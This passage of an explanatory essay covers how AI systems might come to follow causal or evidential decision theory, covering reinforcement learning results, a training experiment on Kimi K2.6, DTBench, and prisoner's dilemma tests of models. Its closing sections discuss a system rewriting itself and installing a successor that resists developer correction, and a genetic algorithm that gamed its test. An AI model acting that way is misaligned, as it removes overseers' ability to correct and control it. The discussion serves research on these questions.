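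- paying in counterfactual mugging, before it knows how the coin fell, if d is above 0.1;
- cooperation with a copy if d is above 0.5.

As a system changes during training, its choices may become weaker evidence about its earlier versions. If so, its successor would stop cooperating with old copies well before it stopped one-boxing in Newcomb problems that rely on old forecasts.

Knowing itself well can also lower d. A language model usually draws its answers at random from a distribution, so two copies with the same prompt cooperate with the same probability p but don't always make the same choice. If the model is unsure of p, its own choice is evidence about p, and so about the copy. If m is the mean of its estimate of p and v is the variance, then

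d = v / (m(1 − m))

A model that knows only that p is either 0 or 1 has a d of 1, so it cooperates. One that considers every value of p equally likely has a variance of 1/12 and a mean of ½, which gives a d of ⅓, so it defects. If a model has read in its developers' logs exactly how often it cooperates, d is 0, and EDT and CDT recommend the same action. A model that uses EDT and expects to read such logs could have a reason to bind itself before reading them.

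A system persuaded of UDT would want to set aside what it had learned, but it would need an earlier prior to return to. An untrained network has random weights and no beliefs, so the system would have to work out what it should have believed. One forum writer has described a similar difficulty for people. Someone unsure about updatelessness might resolve to adopt today's prior if they are ever convinced of it. Once convinced, they could equally decide that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen, had they known of the idea, and adopt the prior they had then. The writer thought that a formal decision theory would settle which prior to use, but that the philosophical ideas people act on may not.

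### What reinforcement learning rewards

Developers also train systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. In the 2021 paper *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what this training produces when rewards depend on the system's policy as well as its actions. In their example, careful driving by a self-driving car may look best in a short trial because other drivers don't know how the car will behave. Once drivers learn that such cars never take risks, they cut in front of the cars.

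Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimate of the reward for each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box holds 10 when full, and the transparent box holds 5. The average rewards are

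One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The learner's policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

A learner earns 10 if it always takes one box and 5 if it always takes both. But whatever p is, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking one. The learner's estimates come to reflect this, so it takes both boxes more and more often, and its average reward falls.

They show that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one where every action it takes is among the best available given that it follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. In a symmetric game against a copy of its own policy, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves, so in the prisoner's dilemma it can settle only on defection. In Death in Damascus, a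 common type of learner that mostly takes whichever action looks best can't settle at all, because the only ratifiable policy chooses each city half the time and this type of learner can never do that.

The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts the learner's actual choice with fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, one-boxing earns more each time, and the learner discovers this through ordinary learning. A learner that stops exploring can also get stuck on one-boxing, because it never collects the evidence that two-boxing pays 5 more.

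These learners come to act as CDT recommends without having any view about decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that a language model trained in such settings might follow CDT more generally.

### Training a model against its twin

Researchers tested this conjecture in 2026 on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wrote 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma without using words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate". In one of them, two vendors must each choose to hold or slash, and the model learns that the other vendor is another instance of itself reading the same sheet. In the basic version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

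For each version, the researchers ran the model 16 times and scored each run by its average result against the other runs. They then strengthened the behaviour of runs that scored above the group's average and weakened that of runs that scored below it. Suppose 90 per cent of a very large group cooperates. The scores are

Cooperate: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Defect: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

The average is 0.9, so training makes defection more likely, even though each would get 1 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. Scoring each run against a fixed set of other runs amounts to comparing actions the way a causal reasoner does.

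The change carried over to abstract questions. When the researchers asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also gave it 130 multiple-choice questions about its attitudes to decision theory. On 24 of these, its answer switched from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on two it switched the other way.

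The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. Ordinary tasks with several agents would reward causal reasoning less directly, but developers may use far more of them. Later training might also override the effect. Still, the experiment shows that training can shift a model towards CDT without anyone arguing for it. If the model could rewrite itself only after such training, it might use CDT to choose its successor.

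### The views of current models

The 130 attitude questions belong to DTBench, a set of 537 questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the other 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands Newcomb-like problems. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on those.

Models that do better on the 407 questions also tend to agree with EDT more often on the attitude questions. In one recent analysis, the correlation was about 0.8 across all models, 0.97 for Anthropic's and 0.55 for OpenAI's. General ability still predicted the answers among models that understood a given scenario equally well. This suggests that the correlation isn't only due to more capable models being better at working out what EDT, which they already favoured, recommends. Nobody knows the cause. One suggestion is that Anthropic's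 models have learned from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, and that other developers' models have learned from Anthropic's.

Anthropic reported the same pattern in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests. As developers look for this tendency, they may begin to train for or against it.

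Agreement with EDT on these questions doesn't show that a model starts from EDT, because FDT and UDT usually give the same answer. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 departed from the EDT answer, excluding those that also test something else. EDT, updateless EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the remaining 17, and only two clearly separate updateful EDT from the updateless theories. One excluded question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT. Opus answered "No" every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model could easily say this without agreeing with CDT.

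The difference between EDT and UDT matters most for a system that reflects late, because only an updateless system would pay Omega over an election whose result it already knew. When researchers ask models directly which theory is correct, many choose FDT or UDT. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 trials. But in another test, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where FDT recommends taking one, until it was told to ignore what most philosophers think. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal check that its author calls an exploration, found that the major models all took one box.

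### Choices in a prisoner's dilemma

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it was playing a single prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a stated similarity to it, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

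Six models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

In its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini often treated the other agent's choice as something it couldn't affect, as a causal reasoner would. Other models took the similarity score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. For the remaining cases, they most often assumed that the other agent would defect, and occasionally that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. In the copy dilemma, the first assumption favours cooperation when similarity is above 50 per cent, and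 the second when it is above 75 per cent. The models mostly presented cooperation as the best choice for themselves and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players.

Other results make it harder to attribute a decision theory to these models. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that represented only random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same score as a measure of difference. An evidential reasoner would respond to the score only as evidence about the other agent, however the prompt worded it.

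All these tests measure what models choose, what they say they believe, or how training changes them from outside. There seems to be no published experiment in which a model chooses a decision theory for its successor or tries to protect its own from change. Such an experiment could ask a model to write the rules its successor will follow in Newcomb's problem, and vary whether the predictor examines the model before or after it writes them. A model that follows causal decision theory would write different rules in the two cases.

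### Systems without a single theory

Martín Soto argues that real agents don't start from a decision theory. He sees them as bundles of heuristics that have survived some selection process. Such a process is very unlikely to produce an agent that is updateless about everything, he argues, but it may produce one that is updateless about some things. His example is people who insist on punishing a wrong even when it no longer does them any good.

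It isn't clear how such an agent would choose a policy for its whole future. Soto compares this to planning a move in a board game and then finding that the rules don't allow it. The agent's current state doesn't determine what it would want in situations it has never represented, and any method of filling in those preferences may bring in later knowledge. He expects real agents to behave more like a small, slow-learning part that recommends policies to a larger, faster one. The larger part might keep paying Omega for a long time, until the small part changed its recommendation.

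Soto suggests that a superintelligent system that gave a precise probability to every possible world might rewrite itself drastically because it expected simulators to reward this. But he thinks real systems use overlapping and imprecise abstractions, which wouldn't support such an extreme step.

The test results fit this account fairly well, since Fable's answers depended on the wording and Haiku's cooperation rose and then vanished as similarity increased. If Soto is right, the calculations for CDT and EDT apply only if one way of reasoning controls the rewrite. In a mixed system, the result of the rewrite could depend on which heuristic the situation happened to trigger, and installing a more consistent successor could make that result permanent.

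### Leaving the choice to the system

If more capable models also understand decision theory better, developers might leave the matter to them. Soares and Fallenstein reject this proposal because, as their copying example showed, a causal reasoner that rewrites itself still ignores its connection to copies made before the rewrite.

They also doubt that good behaviour in tests is enough. They cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit would not have revealed this. Similarly, a system might choose well on every problem its developers thought to test and still go wrong on one they hadn't imagined.

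Soares and Fallenstein suggest a fallback in case nobody solves decision theory in time. The system could try to work out which theory humans would have wanted with more time to think, instead of relying on its own judgement of which is best. A system that uses CDT would then not be choosing its successor by CDT's standards. But developers would still have to trust the system to do this, which involves many decisions, and Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that present knowledge is enough even for that.

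A commenter replying to Garrabrant accepted that a poor decision theory would do some harm in the short term, but thought other problems were far more pressing. Examples were how to make a system search for plans, and learn from limited data, in ways that serve what its developers want. To the commenter, failure on these problems seemed much more likely to be fatal by default. These problems also looked easier to make progress on, and solving decision theory wouldn't help much with them. The commenter thought there was a reasonable chance that decision theory would stop mattering once people understood how to build systems that carry out limited tasks.

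How much the two sides disagree depends partly on whether anyone can correct the system later. If developers can retrain it whenever they learn something new about decision theory, a poor theory does harm only until they correct it. If the system has already installed a successor, the successor will rank its parent's policy above the correction, so it has a reason to resist being corrected. A system that expects a commitment race may install a successor before its developers have finished thinking. Leaving the choice to the system is therefore much less risky if developers can prevent it from rewriting itself until they are ready.
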